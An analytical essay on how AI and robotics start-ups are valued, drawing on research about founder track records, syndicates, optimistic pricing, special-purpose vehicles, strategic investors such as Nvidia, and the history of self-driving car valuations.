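The best-known evidence comes from *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, in which Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) studied founders with venture capital backing and counted a company as a success if it went public. Lerner (2010), one of the four economists, summarizes the results in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 20% for founders who had failed before and 18% for first-time founders.

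If success were pure luck, these three numbers would be about the same. So a founder's past success gives investors some predictive information, though 70% of the proven founders' next companies didn't go public.

Part of the advantage seems to be good timing. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had succeeded in a good industry and year for start-ups, such as computers in 1983, did better with their next company than founders who had succeeded by beating their competitors in a worse year. The first group also tended to pick a good industry and year the next time, so their timing may not have been just luck.

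Successful founders don't seem to owe their advantage to getting better investors. In an earlier working paper, *Skill vs Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, the same economists found that backing from a more experienced venture firm improved the chance of success only for founders without a successful record.

Better access to staff and customers is harder to rule out. Gompers and colleagues argue that suppliers and customers commit more to a founder they expect to succeed, which makes success more likely. A later experiment on AngelList's job site makes this more plausible. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues found that job seekers showed significantly more interest in a start-up when they learned it had a top-tier investor. A famous founder probably attracts applicants in the same way. If so, reputation is partly self-fulfilling,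 and paying for it can be sensible even if the founder has no unusual skill.

### What would a fair premium be?

Suppose two start-ups would be worth the same amount if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. One has a proven founder and a 30% chance of success, and the other has a first-time founder and an 18% chance. The fair price of the proven founder's company is then

30% ÷ 18% ≈ 1.67 times

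the price of the other, a premium of 67%. For a founder who has failed before, the fair premium is only 11%.

Hark's pre-money valuation was about $5.3 billion. If Adcock's record added 67% to the price, the same company under a first-time founder would have been worth about $3.2 billion. Hark had no product, but investors were paying similar prices for other new AI companies. Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025, was valued at $6 billion in October 2026, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Much of Hark's price may therefore reflect enthusiasm for AI rather than Adcock's record.

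The 67% is only a rough guide because it treats all successes as equally large. A founder who was more likely to build one of the few companies that earn most of the money would deserve a larger premium, but counting listings can't show whether proven founders are more likely to do so.

Researchers also disagree about whether investors pay too much for a founder's record. *Skill vs Luck* found that venture capitalists earned higher returns on successful serial founders, which suggests that they paid too little for those founders' records. Nahata found that serial founders' start-ups performed worse, despite their better deals. The two results may be compatible, because serial founders as a group include many who failed, and Nahata found that investors fund them sooner, when there is less to judge. Investors may also have learned to value a good record and bid prices up until the extra returns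 disappeared.

### Does the business outlast its founders?

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from their business plans to their stock-market listings. According to Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, the companies mostly stayed in the same line of business, but many of their managers were replaced. This suggests that investors should worry more about the business than about who runs it.

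But all 50 companies succeeded well enough to list, so the sample excludes any start-up that collapsed when its founder left. It may also exclude start-ups that had a poor idea and a founder clever enough to abandon it. The founders may also have done their most important work before anyone replaced them. This would fit the theory Bernstein and colleagues favour, that the founder makes the company distinctive early on, and the company must later make its managers replaceable to raise large sums from outsiders.

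Many robotics companies are raising large sums while still at the early stage in this theory. Figure has a valuation that most listed companies never reach, but it still depends heavily on Adcock to explain what its robots will do.

### Brett Adcock's four companies

Adcock co-founded Vettery, a recruitment website, and sold it to the staffing company Adecco. He then founded Archer, which develops electric aircraft, and took it public before starting Figure and Hark, according to *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* (2026).

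Gompers and colleagues count a company as a success if it goes public, even if its shares later collapse, but not if it is sold, however profitably. By that definition, only Archer among Adcock's companies counts so far. A listing shows that investors wanted the shares, not that customers wanted the product, so Adcock's record is better evidence that he can raise money than that he can sell millions of robots.

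A founder's ability to raise money is still worth something, because a promising robotics company can fail if nobody will fund its next stage. A founder who can reliably find that money makes such a failure less likely, but can also keep a bad project going for longer.

Adcock also seems to have a good sense of timing. He founded Figure about three years before the humanoid funding boom of 2025. Nobody knows yet whether he was early to a large market or only to investors' enthusiasm for one.

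Hark's investors could judge Adcock on more than his public reputation. Parkway Venture Capital, which led Figure's 2025 round, also led Hark's, and Nvidia and Salesforce's venture arm invested too, according to Intel Capital's *Hark Raises $700M Series A at a $6B Valuation*. They had presumably seen how Adcock ran Figure. He had also shown confidence in Hark by putting in $100 million of his own money, according to OODA Loop's *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive universal AI interface*. Outsiders had much less to judge, because Hark had revealed so little about what it was building.

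Hark launched its first software, Hark Pro, in October 2026, with a free version and a paid subscription. Its hardware was still to come, according to Wong's *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (2026). Adcock runs both companies, so investors in each get only part of his time.

Adcock's four companies are also in very different fields, and his record in one may be weak evidence of how he'll do in another. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2016) found in *When Do Ventures Founded by Research Oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform* that when founders with a research background start a company outside their own field, co-founders with complementary experience can make up for what they lack, but investors with complementary skills can't. Adcock isn't a researcher, so the study applies to him only loosely, but it suggests that the engineers he recruits matter more than the chipmakers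 who invest.

### When the team is the asset

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI research, and was chief scientist of OpenAI. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which reached a $5 billion valuation three months later and about $30 billion in 2025. It had no revenue, kept its research secret and had no plans to sell a product soon. These details come from 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's explanation that SSI owed its valuation to its reputation.

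Unlike Adcock, Sutskever has stayed in his own field. But his record consists of research results, so the 30% success rate for founders who had already taken a company public doesn't cover him.

SSI's investors have some protection that a robot maker's investors may lack. A failed robot maker's factory and unsold machines may fetch little. But if SSI fails, other AI companies might still pay a lot for its researchers, because few people can do their work. The price of the team, plus any unspent cash, sets a floor under SSI's value.

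To see how much this protects investors, suppose that they all have a standard liquidation preference, and ignore the cash. SSI raised $1 billion in its 2024 round, and 33 people now list it as their employer on LinkedIn. A buyer would need to pay about $30 million per person for those first investors to get their money back. By mid-2026 SSI had raised $7 billion, so the buyer would need to pay

$7 billion ÷ 33 ≈ $212 million per person.

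That is a lot even for a star researcher, and few of the 33 are likely to be stars. The floor therefore protected the early investors much better than it protects the later ones. It also can't explain most of the price. If the whole team would sell for $3 billion, the floor is only a tenth of the $30 billion valuation.

Nvidia had more than Sutskever's reputation to judge by when it agreed in July 2026 to invest a reported $5 billion in SSI. It said it had first looked closely at the company's secret research. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI might be close to releasing its first model.

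The floor also depends on the team staying together until somebody buys the company. A competitor can instead hire the researchers one at a time, and the company's investors then get nothing, although some buyers do pay the company as part of a deal to hire its staff. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left in June 2025.

Thinking Machines is an AI lab led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. A third of its team had left by November 2026, some for Meta, according to the Russian report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). The company was nevertheless preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion, more than three times its earlier $12 billion.

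Losing a third of the team should have lowered the price if investors were paying mainly for the team, but the company had also made progress. In July it released its first AI model, Inkling, which anyone can download, according to Fortune's *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026). Investors may think the model is worth more than the people who left, or that Murati can replace them. Nvidia was also expected to supply about half of the money, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026), and a company that sells chips to AI labs has reasons to invest that have little to do with Murati's reputation.

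## What do syndicates and strategic investors do to the price?

A syndicate is the group of investors who buy into the same funding round, normally at a price the lead investor negotiated. The average venture-backed company has three investors, and companies that reach a third round have nearly four, according to *Coordination Frictions in Venture Capital Syndicates* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018). Figure named eleven investors in 2025. Some of them, such as Nvidia, were strategic investors, meaning operating companies that invest partly for business reasons.

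### What the other investors add

The other investors in a syndicate can give the lead investor a second opinion, help run the company and help fund later rounds. Their money matters a great deal in robotics, because a company with a working prototype may need $1 billion for the next stage, more than most venture funds could provide alone.

Extra investors seem to help mainly after they have invested, by contributing management skills, rather than by giving the lead a second opinion beforehand. If leads mainly wanted a second opinion, they would share the investments they had doubts about and keep the obvious winners for themselves, so shared investments would earn lower returns. Brander, Amit and Antweiler tested this on Canadian data in *Venture-Capital Syndication* and found that shared investments earned higher returns.

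Investors may also have reasons to hide their real opinions, since nobody else can check them. Cestone, Lerner and White (2014), in *The Design of Syndicates in Venture Capital*, work out how a lead investor could divide future profits so that its partners have a reason to be truthful. In their model, a lead should avoid partners much more experienced than itself, even when it could recruit them.

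### How much does a list of names prove?

A company can announce eleven investors whether or not all eleven studied it. Suppose an investor who studies a company judges correctly 60% of the time whether the price is fair, and that beforehand the price is equally likely to be fair or too high. If eleven investors study the company independently and all approve, the chance that the price is fair is

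1.5^11 ÷ (1.5^11 + 1) ≈ 99%,

where 1.5 is the ratio of 60% to 40%. If only the lead studies it and the other ten copy the lead, the chance is 60%. Outsiders would see the same press release in both cases.

Press releases also leave out the investors who said no. If eleven investors approved and another eleven studied the company and declined, their opinions would cancel out, and the chance would return to 50%.

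Copying the lead investor can be sensible for each of the others, because studying a robot maker takes time and the lead usually has the most money at stake. But the more investors copy, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the price is right.

Helbing, Mohamed and Yoon (2023) studied private equity and venture capital deals from 1985 to 2017 and found that syndicates improved performance, but repeated syndicates of the same investors harmed it. The harm was smaller in high-tech deals and among experienced investors, so the result gives only mild cause for concern about Parkway, Nvidia and Salesforce, which backed both Figure and Hark.

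Even investors who do their own checks may rely on plans that later change. In a lawsuit filed two months after Figure's 2025 round, a whistleblower named Gruendel said he had briefed two potential investors on Figure's safety plan, according to MEXC. Both invested, and he says the company then changed the plan. Figure denies his allegations.

Some venture firms may buy shares in a famous company mainly so they can list it among their holdings when they raise their next fund, even if they buy late and at a high price. *The Syndication of Venture Capital Investments* (Lerner, 1994) examined 271 biotechnology companies and found that when experienced investors first joined in a later round, the company was usually doing well. Those investors may have been trying to improve their image, but they may also have been waiting for evidence that the company would succeed.

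### Who in a syndicate wants a low price?

Buyers normally want a low price, but many buyers in a funding round already own part of the company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that an existing investor who sits out the round is purely a seller, who wants the new shares to be expensive so that its own stake shrinks less. An existing investor who takes part is both a buyer and a seller.

An investor that already owns part of a company benefits from a lower price in a new round only if its share of the new money is larger than its share of the company. Suppose it owns 10% of a company that is raising $1 billion. If it contributes $50 million, it ends up with 9.5% at a pre-money valuation of $9 billion and 9.75% at $19 billion, so it prefers the higher price. If it contributes $100 million, it ends up with 10% at any price.

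Lerner found that venture investors often keep their ownership share constant in later rounds. The price doesn't change how much of the company these investors own, but a higher price lets them report a larger gain to their backers.

Newcomers therefore have the clearest reason to bargain, but they know the least about the company. Existing investors have watched the team work but, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note, can't credibly pass on much of what they have learned. Newcomers can read the audited accounts, but for a pre-revenue company those mostly show how fast it spends money.

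### Why optimists set the price

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when people disagree about what a share is worth and can't easily bet against it, the price reflects the optimists' opinion rather than the average one. Start-ups are an extreme case because betting against their shares is practically impossible.

Suppose 100 investors can each put $100 million into a robot maker. Their median estimate of its value is $10 billion, and about two-thirds of the estimates lie between $3.3 billion and $30 billion. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the tenth-highest is about $41 billion. A company that wants $1 billion needs only ten investors, so it can sell shares at a $41 billion valuation even though the typical investor thinks it is worth about a quarter of that.

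To raise $3 billion, the company would need thirty investors, and the price would fall to about $18 billion. To raise $5 billion, it would need half of all the investors, and the price would be $10 billion. This is why selling a small stake in a company can produce such a high valuation.

The price also rises with disagreement. If two-thirds of the estimates were between $6.7 billion and $15 billion, with the same middle estimate, the company could raise its $1 billion at a valuation of only about $17 billion. People disagree most about technologies that nobody has tried to sell, so by Miller's argument, overpricing should be greatest where there is the least evidence. The price can also fall without bad news, because a year of ordinary sales figures might leave the middle estimate at $10 billion but bring the other estimates closer to it.

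If all investors fully corrected for the winner's curse, there would be no overpricing. So the argument holds only if some investors trust their own judgement too much, which seems plausible. Optimists can also be right. In 1999, even the highest estimates of Google's value were probably far too low.

### Special-purpose vehicles

Most optimistic investors can't invest $100 million alone, but special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) let them pool smaller sums. An SPV can appear in a company's records as a single shareholder. It may buy shares from the company or from an existing shareholder, or buy into another vehicle that holds the shares, as Cooley's *SEC eyes pre-IPO share sales as private market retail access expands* (2026) explains.

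Trading in private shares on EquityZen more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025, after shares in several AI-related companies rose sharply when they listed, according to Bloomberg's *Roaring AI-Linked Debuts Drive Demand for Pre-IPO Shares* (2025).

The SEC's August 2026 case, *Andrew Spaventa; The Spaventa Group LLC; TSG Capital Advisors LLC*, alleges that Spaventa's firms raised more than $74 million from over 800 mostly retail investors, an average of about $90,000 each. According to the SEC, more than 100 sales agents cold-called potential buyers, many of them retired. The firms promised upfront fees of at most 12.5%, but investors paid on average 46% more than Spaventa had paid for the same holdings. At that markup, an investor who puts in $100 gets shares that cost Spaventa about $68.

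According to the complaint, as Fortune (2026) describes it, more than 90% of the funds' holdings were stakes in other funds that claimed to hold the shares, which added a second layer of fees. Spaventa had not yet responded in court at the time.

Layering vehicles is expensive for investors even when everyone is honest. Suppose an investor puts $100 into a vehicle that buys into a second vehicle, and each takes 10% upfront and 20% of any profit. Only $81 goes into shares. If the share price then doubles, the shares are worth $162, but the investor gets about $138 after both vehicles take their cut of the profit, a gain of 38%.

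Layers also make it hard to check that the shares exist. In another case from August 2026, the SEC accused Adit Ventures, which ran more than 60 funds for over 1,000 investors, of several kinds of fraud. One of its vehicles allegedly claimed to own 32,000 shares of the payments company Klarna but owned nothing (Opalesque, 2026). In both cases, the operator allegedly bought shares and sold them to its own clients at a much higher price, according to Fox Rothschild's *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market With Two Back-to-Back Actions*. Regulators choose the worst cases, so these two don't show how common fraud is.

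FINRA's *Know the Risks of Pre-IPO Funds and Potential Fraud* (2026), a warning from the body that oversees American brokers, adds that buyers may struggle to value what they own. If the company hasn't approved the share transfer, they might not own any of its stock.

### Figure's dispute with the marketplaces

Figure has told the public to assume that anyone offering an investment in the company, even an indirect one, lacks its permission. Besides the four marketplaces, it names one seller, Audeo Ventures, and offers to confirm whether a particular transfer is authorised.

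The marketplaces dispute this kind of accusation. Hiive and Forge, which were also on Anthropic's similar list, both said they only handle transfers the company has approved, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name from the list.

Companies may also find such rules hard to enforce. Some SPVs sign a private agreement with an authorised shareholder instead of buying shares, and Axios describes these agreements as nearly impossible for a company to police. In Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, a company needs a shareholder's consent to add a restriction to shares they already own.

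Figure says it wants to protect people from scams, and the SEC's cases suggest the danger is real. The same rules also keep lower-priced resales from undercutting its 2025 valuation.

SPVs can affect the official valuation if they buy new shares in a funding round. A company that large institutions have turned down could raise $100 million from about 1,100 people like Spaventa's clients, and its valuation would look the same as one that pension funds had agreed to. SPVs that buy existing shares don't change the official valuation, and neither do their fees. Someone who paid 46% above Figure's 2025 price would be valuing the company at about $57 billion, but its official valuation would still be $39 billion.

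### When overpaying is rational

A strategic investor can knowingly pay more than the shares are worth, because it may gain in other ways. A chipmaker may sell more chips, and a carmaker may learn before its competitors which factory jobs robots can do.

Suppose a robot maker is worth $20 billion after a funding round, but sells its shares at a valuation of $39 billion. An investor who puts in $1 billion gets shares worth $513 million. A venture fund would simply lose $487 million. A chipmaker that keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales as profit would break even if the investment brought it about $810 million of extra chip orders. In general, the highest valuation it can accept is

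fair value × investment ÷ (investment − extra profit).

If the extra profit is $300 million, a chipmaker investing $1 billion can accept a valuation of up to about $29 billion. If it invests only $400 million for the same extra profit, it can accept $80 billion. If it invests $300 million or less, it can accept any valuation, because the profit from the chip orders alone repays the investment. Strategic investors who buy small stakes therefore have little reason to care about the price.

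The extra orders work like a discount on the shares for the investor that receives them. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation and earns $360 million from orders it wouldn't otherwise have received, its shares cost it $640 million on net. That is equivalent to investing at a valuation of about $25 billion, while everyone else in the syndicate invested at $39 billion.

The chipmaker has no business reason to overpay, though, if the robot maker would have bought the same chips anyway. Even if the investment would bring extra profit, a sensible chipmaker would try to get the shares at a fair price and keep that profit.

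A strategic stake can also be a hedge, an investment that pays off when something else goes badly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who directed its investment strategy, had admitted by October 2026 that he worried demand for AI would cool or another product would replace Nvidia's chips, according to IT之家. Three customers provided 44% of Nvidia's sales in the six months to July 2026. Backing many smaller AI companies could make it less dependent on those three.

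Nvidia can also afford to be careless about the price. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to late October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Its revenue in the last three of those months was $115.8 billion, so the $1 billion it discussed putting into Figure is less than one day's sales.

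### Who has invested in whom?

The table shows robotics investments by four large companies.

| Investor | Robotics company | Part in the round | Possible gain besides the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Figure, Neura, Agile Robots, Walden | Joined all four, led none | Sales of chips; wider use of its robotics software |
| SoftBank | Agile Robots | Led in 2021 and 2026 | A central part of its AI strategy |
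| Amazon | Neura | Joined | Robots for its warehouses |
| Toyota | Walden | Co-led | Robots for its factories |

Nvidia has backed four companies that compete with one another. An ordinary investor in Figure needs Figure to beat Agile Robots, but Nvidia can sell chips to both. Its investment in a company is therefore some evidence that it believes in humanoid robots, but much weaker evidence that it expects that company to win.

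The investors in a round may also have ties to one another. Walden's backers include Nvidia and the venture arm of CoreWeave, a cloud company, according to InternetUA. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put $2 billion into CoreWeave six months earlier. Nvidia and CoreWeave may well have decided separately, but their decisions shouldn't count as two unrelated opinions.

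SoftBank looks more like it is trying to build a robotics business. It agreed to buy the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss engineering group, for $5.4 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal, according to Stanciuc. That may have made Agile Robots more valuable to SoftBank, because there are few other large robotics companies to buy into. Agreeing to the $8.5 billion valuation also raised the paper value of SoftBank's earlier stake. But if SoftBank bought most of the new shares, as lead investors often do, it still had a good reason to bargain for a lower price.

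Neura's syndicate covers much of what a humanoid robot company needs. Tech Times lists Nvidia for computing, Qualcomm for low-power chips, Bosch and Schaeffler for parts and manufacturing, and Amazon as a likely customer. If these companies give Neura cheaper parts or early orders, their investment makes Neura more valuable, and a higher price can be fair for everyone.

### Did strategic investors raise the prices?

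Funding announcements don't show whether strategic investors affected the price, because all the investors in a round normally pay the same price. Other investors led two of the largest rounds. Parkway, a venture firm, led Figure's, and Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, led Neura's. Strategic investors affected those prices only if their participation made the lead investors willing to pay more.

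A large company that has tested a robot seems to know something that a venture fund doesn't. Fortune describes Figure's early agreement with BMW as a signal to venture investors that Figure was a company to watch, although BMW wasn't an investor and had only agreed to try the robots. Venture funds may respond at least as strongly when a manufacturer also buys shares.

The talks between Nvidia and Figure in October 2026 suggest that there is a limit to what strategic investors will pay. Nvidia has about as much to gain from Figure's success as any supplier, and Figure had built hundreds of robots since its last round. Yet the price under discussion was about the same as a year earlier.

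A strategic investor can also make it harder for a company to raise later rounds. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that experienced founders warn new ones about some corporate investors, because corporations can change their priorities at short notice. When a corporate investor stops investing, outsiders can't tell whether it has lost interest in the field or learned something bad about the company.

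### Money that comes back as orders

The money a strategic investor puts into a company sometimes returns to the investor through purchases of its products, which critics call circular financing. In the clearest robotics example, Nvidia has invested in both Figure and the cloud company Nscale. Figure has promised to spend $3.5 billion on computing from Nscale, and Nscale has agreed to invest in Figure. The computing will run on as many as 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to DonanımHaber's *Figure, insansı robotları için GPU ordusu kuruyor*.

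Koetsier reports that Nvidia's financing of Nscale matched the size of Figure's commitment, and that Nscale was preparing to go public and hoped for a valuation of $25 billion. Figure's $3.5 billion contract makes Nscale look more valuable to potential investors, even though Figure has little revenue.

All three companies can benefit before Figure has sold many robots. Figure gets an investor and computing power, Nscale gets a contract to show its own investors, and Nvidia gets demand for its chips. But unless customers other than these three companies eventually pay for robots, Figure can keep paying for computing only by raising more money from investors.

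Some smaller deals are circular too. Schaeffler owns shares in Humanoid and has ordered its robots, so some of the money it invested could return to it as machines. An outsider who treats the order and the investment as separate proof of demand and confidence is counting one company's opinion twice.

The Federal Reserve raised a related concern about AI in November 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, chipmakers often support loans to their customers by guaranteeing the chips' future value, and they often buy shares in the same customers. The chipmakers could therefore lose much more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia's credit guarantees had reached $118 billion. Analyst James Kisner told her that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and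 the value of its investments.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, defends the investments as a "flywheel", in which Nvidia's money helps AI companies grow and their growth increases demand for its products. She also says Nvidia looks closely at a customer's plans and finances before helping to pay for a data centre.

This defence has some merit. The chips in a circular deal are real, and Figure can use them to train better robots. Lending to customers is also an old practice, and a supplier may know better than a bank which customers are likely to succeed. Some of Nvidia's investments have done very well. Its $5 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth $30 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Dina.

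Circular deals also can't explain most of Nvidia's sales. Over nine months, it spent about half of one quarter's revenue on other companies' shares, and some of those companies aren't customers. Robots, cars and drones account for about $10 billion of its roughly $303 billion in annual revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If all of those sales were circular, losing them would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about 3%.

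The money matters far more to the robot makers than to Nvidia. A $1 billion investment from Nvidia would equal more than half of what Koetsier says Figure had raised by September. If Nvidia cut back for reasons unrelated to robots, Figure could lose an investor just as its computing bills started to arrive, and other investors would have to guess why Nvidia had stopped.

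## What happened to the self-driving companies?

Self-driving vehicles are the closest precedent for humanoid robots. Their developers also promised that AI would take over physical work, and reached valuations in the billions long before they had many customers. Seven of the best-known developers passed $2 billion between 2018 and 2021. Ford and Volkswagen have since closed Argo AI, and General Motors has closed Cruise's taxi service. Embark, Zoox and Uber's self-driving unit sold for less than their earlier valuations. Aurora's shares fell far below their listing price. Only Waymo, majority-owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth several times what outside investors first paid.

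### The carmakers' bets

In February 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up that was only a few months old. In July 2019 Volkswagen committed $2.6 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash and a self-driving subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion. That deal valued Argo at a little over $7 billion. When it closed in 2020, Ford booked a $3.5 billion gain on its stake, although Argo had no commercial service.

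Argo's highest valuation, about $12.4 billion, came from a July 2021 deal that raised no cash. The ride-hailing company Lyft received 2.5% of Argo in return for data and access to its passengers.

Fifteen months later, Argo was closing. It had failed to find new investors, and Ford and Volkswagen had decided to stop funding it. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion and Volkswagen by about €1.9 billion. Argo's cars had been improving, and in May 2022 it had begun running some without drivers in Miami and Austin. But Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving vehicles at scale were a long way off, and Ford preferred to spend the money on driver assistance.

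General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 and later sold parts of it to outside investors. SoftBank's investment in May 2018 valued Cruise at $11.5 billion, and Honda's that October valued it at $14.6 billion. The valuation reached $19 billion in May 2019 and $30 billion in January 2021, when Microsoft invested. It had grown 2.6-fold before Cruise first charged for a driverless ride in June 2022.

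SoftBank got out of Cruise in time, selling its stake to GM in March 2022 for $2.1 billion, more than twice the $900 million it had first invested. According to a report mentioned in a Deadline Detroit column, GM was still insisting that year that Cruise was worth $30 billion, even as it bought back an investor's shares at a much lower valuation.

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and within months it told employees that their shares had lost more than half their value.

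GM kept funding its robotaxi business for another year, then stopped in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business by then. GM could have afforded to continue, as Deadline Detroit estimates that it spent roughly $25 billion in three years buying back its own shares.

### Uber's unit and Zoox

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The death had "a chilling effect" on the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). Even so, 13 months later Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

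Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, when it was cutting costs and trying to show shareholders that it could make a profit. Aurora bought the unit with its own shares, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion. Uber received no cash and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Zoox, a California company, was designing a robotaxi from scratch, with no steering wheel. Its valuation reached $3.2 billion in July 2018. By spring 2020 it needed a lot more money, and the pandemic had made investors cautious. Amazon bought it that June for a reported $1.2 billion.

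Zoox's headline valuation fell by more than 60%, but its investors may have lost little or nothing. They had put in about $1 billion, and standard liquidation preferences would have returned all of it. In that case, the founders and employees bore most of the loss.

### Two truck companies on the stock market

Embark and Aurora, which both developed self-driving trucks, listed in November 2021 by merging with SPACs. Embark's merger valued it at about $5.2 billion. In March 2023 it laid off most of its staff, and in May the software company Applied Intuition agreed to buy it for $71 million, almost 99% less than its valuation 18 months earlier.

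Aurora listed at $10 a share, which valued it at about $11 billion. By the end of 2022 its shares cost little more than $1. Aurora had enough cash to keep working, though, and being listed made it easier to sell more shares. It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and its shares ended that year at around $4.

If Aurora had stayed private and raised no money in 2022, its official valuation would probably still have been the $10 billion set in the Uber deal. Cruise, which was private, kept its $30 billion valuation through that year.

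### Promised and actual launch dates

| Company | What it promised | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless rides for its passengers | Within "months" of late 2017 | Public driverless service in Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Cruise | Robotaxis in big cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides from June 2022 to October 2023 |
| Zoox | Public robotaxi service | 2020 | Free rides in Las Vegas from September 2025 |
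| Argo AI (Ford) | Robotaxis in large numbers | 2021 | Never |
| Aurora | Driverless freight | Late 2023 | Spring 2025 |
| Embark | Driverless freight | 2024 | Never |

Waymo's promise comes from Low (2019), who lists several others that Waymo missed. The four companies that did launch were between one and five years later than their own target dates. They had an incentive to choose optimistic dates while they were raising money, but outside experts, including the analysts who valued Waymo, also expected launches too early.

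### Waymo's valuation

Waymo began as a Google research project in 2009. The table shows its valuations alongside the service it was running at the time. The first three are estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley, and nobody bought shares at those prices.

| Date | Valuation | Source of the valuation | Waymo's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | $70 billion | Morgan Stanley | Tests |
| 2018 | $175 billion | Morgan Stanley | Tests |
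| September 2019 | $105 billion | Morgan Stanley | At least 1,000 users near Phoenix, often with a safety driver |
| March 2020 | About $30 billion | First outside round | Much the same |
| June 2021 | About $30 billion | Analysts, after the second round | Thousands of driverless trips in Phoenix so far |
| October 2024 | Over $45 billion | Funding round | Paid rides in three cities |
| February 2026 | $126 billion | Funding round | More than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas |
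| December 2026 | About $140 billion | Talks on a sale of employees' shares | 15 cities |

*Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber* (Shen, 2017) reported that Morgan Stanley's first estimate already made Waymo a potential rival to Uber and Tesla in value. The bank raised its estimate to $175 billion a year later. In September 2019 its analyst Brian Nowak cut the estimate by 40%, admitting that the bank had underestimated how long Waymo would need safety drivers. He was still optimistic about the technology in the long run, according to BNN Bloomberg.

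Waymo's first outside investors valued the company at about $30 billion in March 2020, according to a Financial Times report cited in CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020). That was 71% below Morgan Stanley's estimate of six months earlier, though there had been no accident or other disaster in between. The investors were spending their clients' money and could bargain, whereas the analysts had nothing at stake. The round eventually raised $3 billion, according to Waymo's *T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek Capital, Fidelity, and others join first round* (2020).

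Waymo then became the first company to open a driverless service to the public, but its valuation hardly changed. It raised $2.5 billion in June 2021, when it had given only thousands of driverless rides, according to Waymo's *Transforming mobility with the confidence of world-class investors* (2021). Fortune (2026) reports that analysts still valued it at about $30 billion. Its October 2024 round valued it at a little over $45 billion, according to The Star's *Waymo seeks to raise US$16bil in financing round* (2026).

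The valuation then nearly tripled in 16 months, and this time the business grew about as fast. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, so its valuation per weekly ride only rose from about $300,000 to about $315,000. Between 2017 and 2020, the estimates of Waymo's value had risen by $105 billion and then fallen by $145 billion while it had almost no business.

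Even the latest valuation, eight years later, is below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate, although an investor who believed that estimate would have been right about the technology.

### How solid is Waymo's current price?

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, but about $13 billion of it was due to come from Alphabet, according to The Star, so outside investors bought only about 2.4% of the company. Those investors, who included Sequoia and other experienced firms, had reason to care about the price, but Alphabet had little if it was keeping its ownership share constant. The talks of December 2026 are at an early stage. Buyers would spend about $500 million on employees' shares, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), which is less than 0.4% of the company at a valuation of $140 billion.

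Waymo's revenue is still small relative to its valuation. Alphabet doesn't publish this figure separately, but the division that contains Waymo had sales of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). If all those sales were Waymo's, its $126 billion valuation would be about 85 times its annualized revenue.

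In October 2026 Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, at an interest rate reported to be 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina (2026), in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*). Lenders get paid before shareholders, and this loan is only 4% of the February valuation of $126 billion. If lenders were sure they could sell Waymo for close to that much, they would hardly need such a high rate, so they were probably thinking more about its losses.

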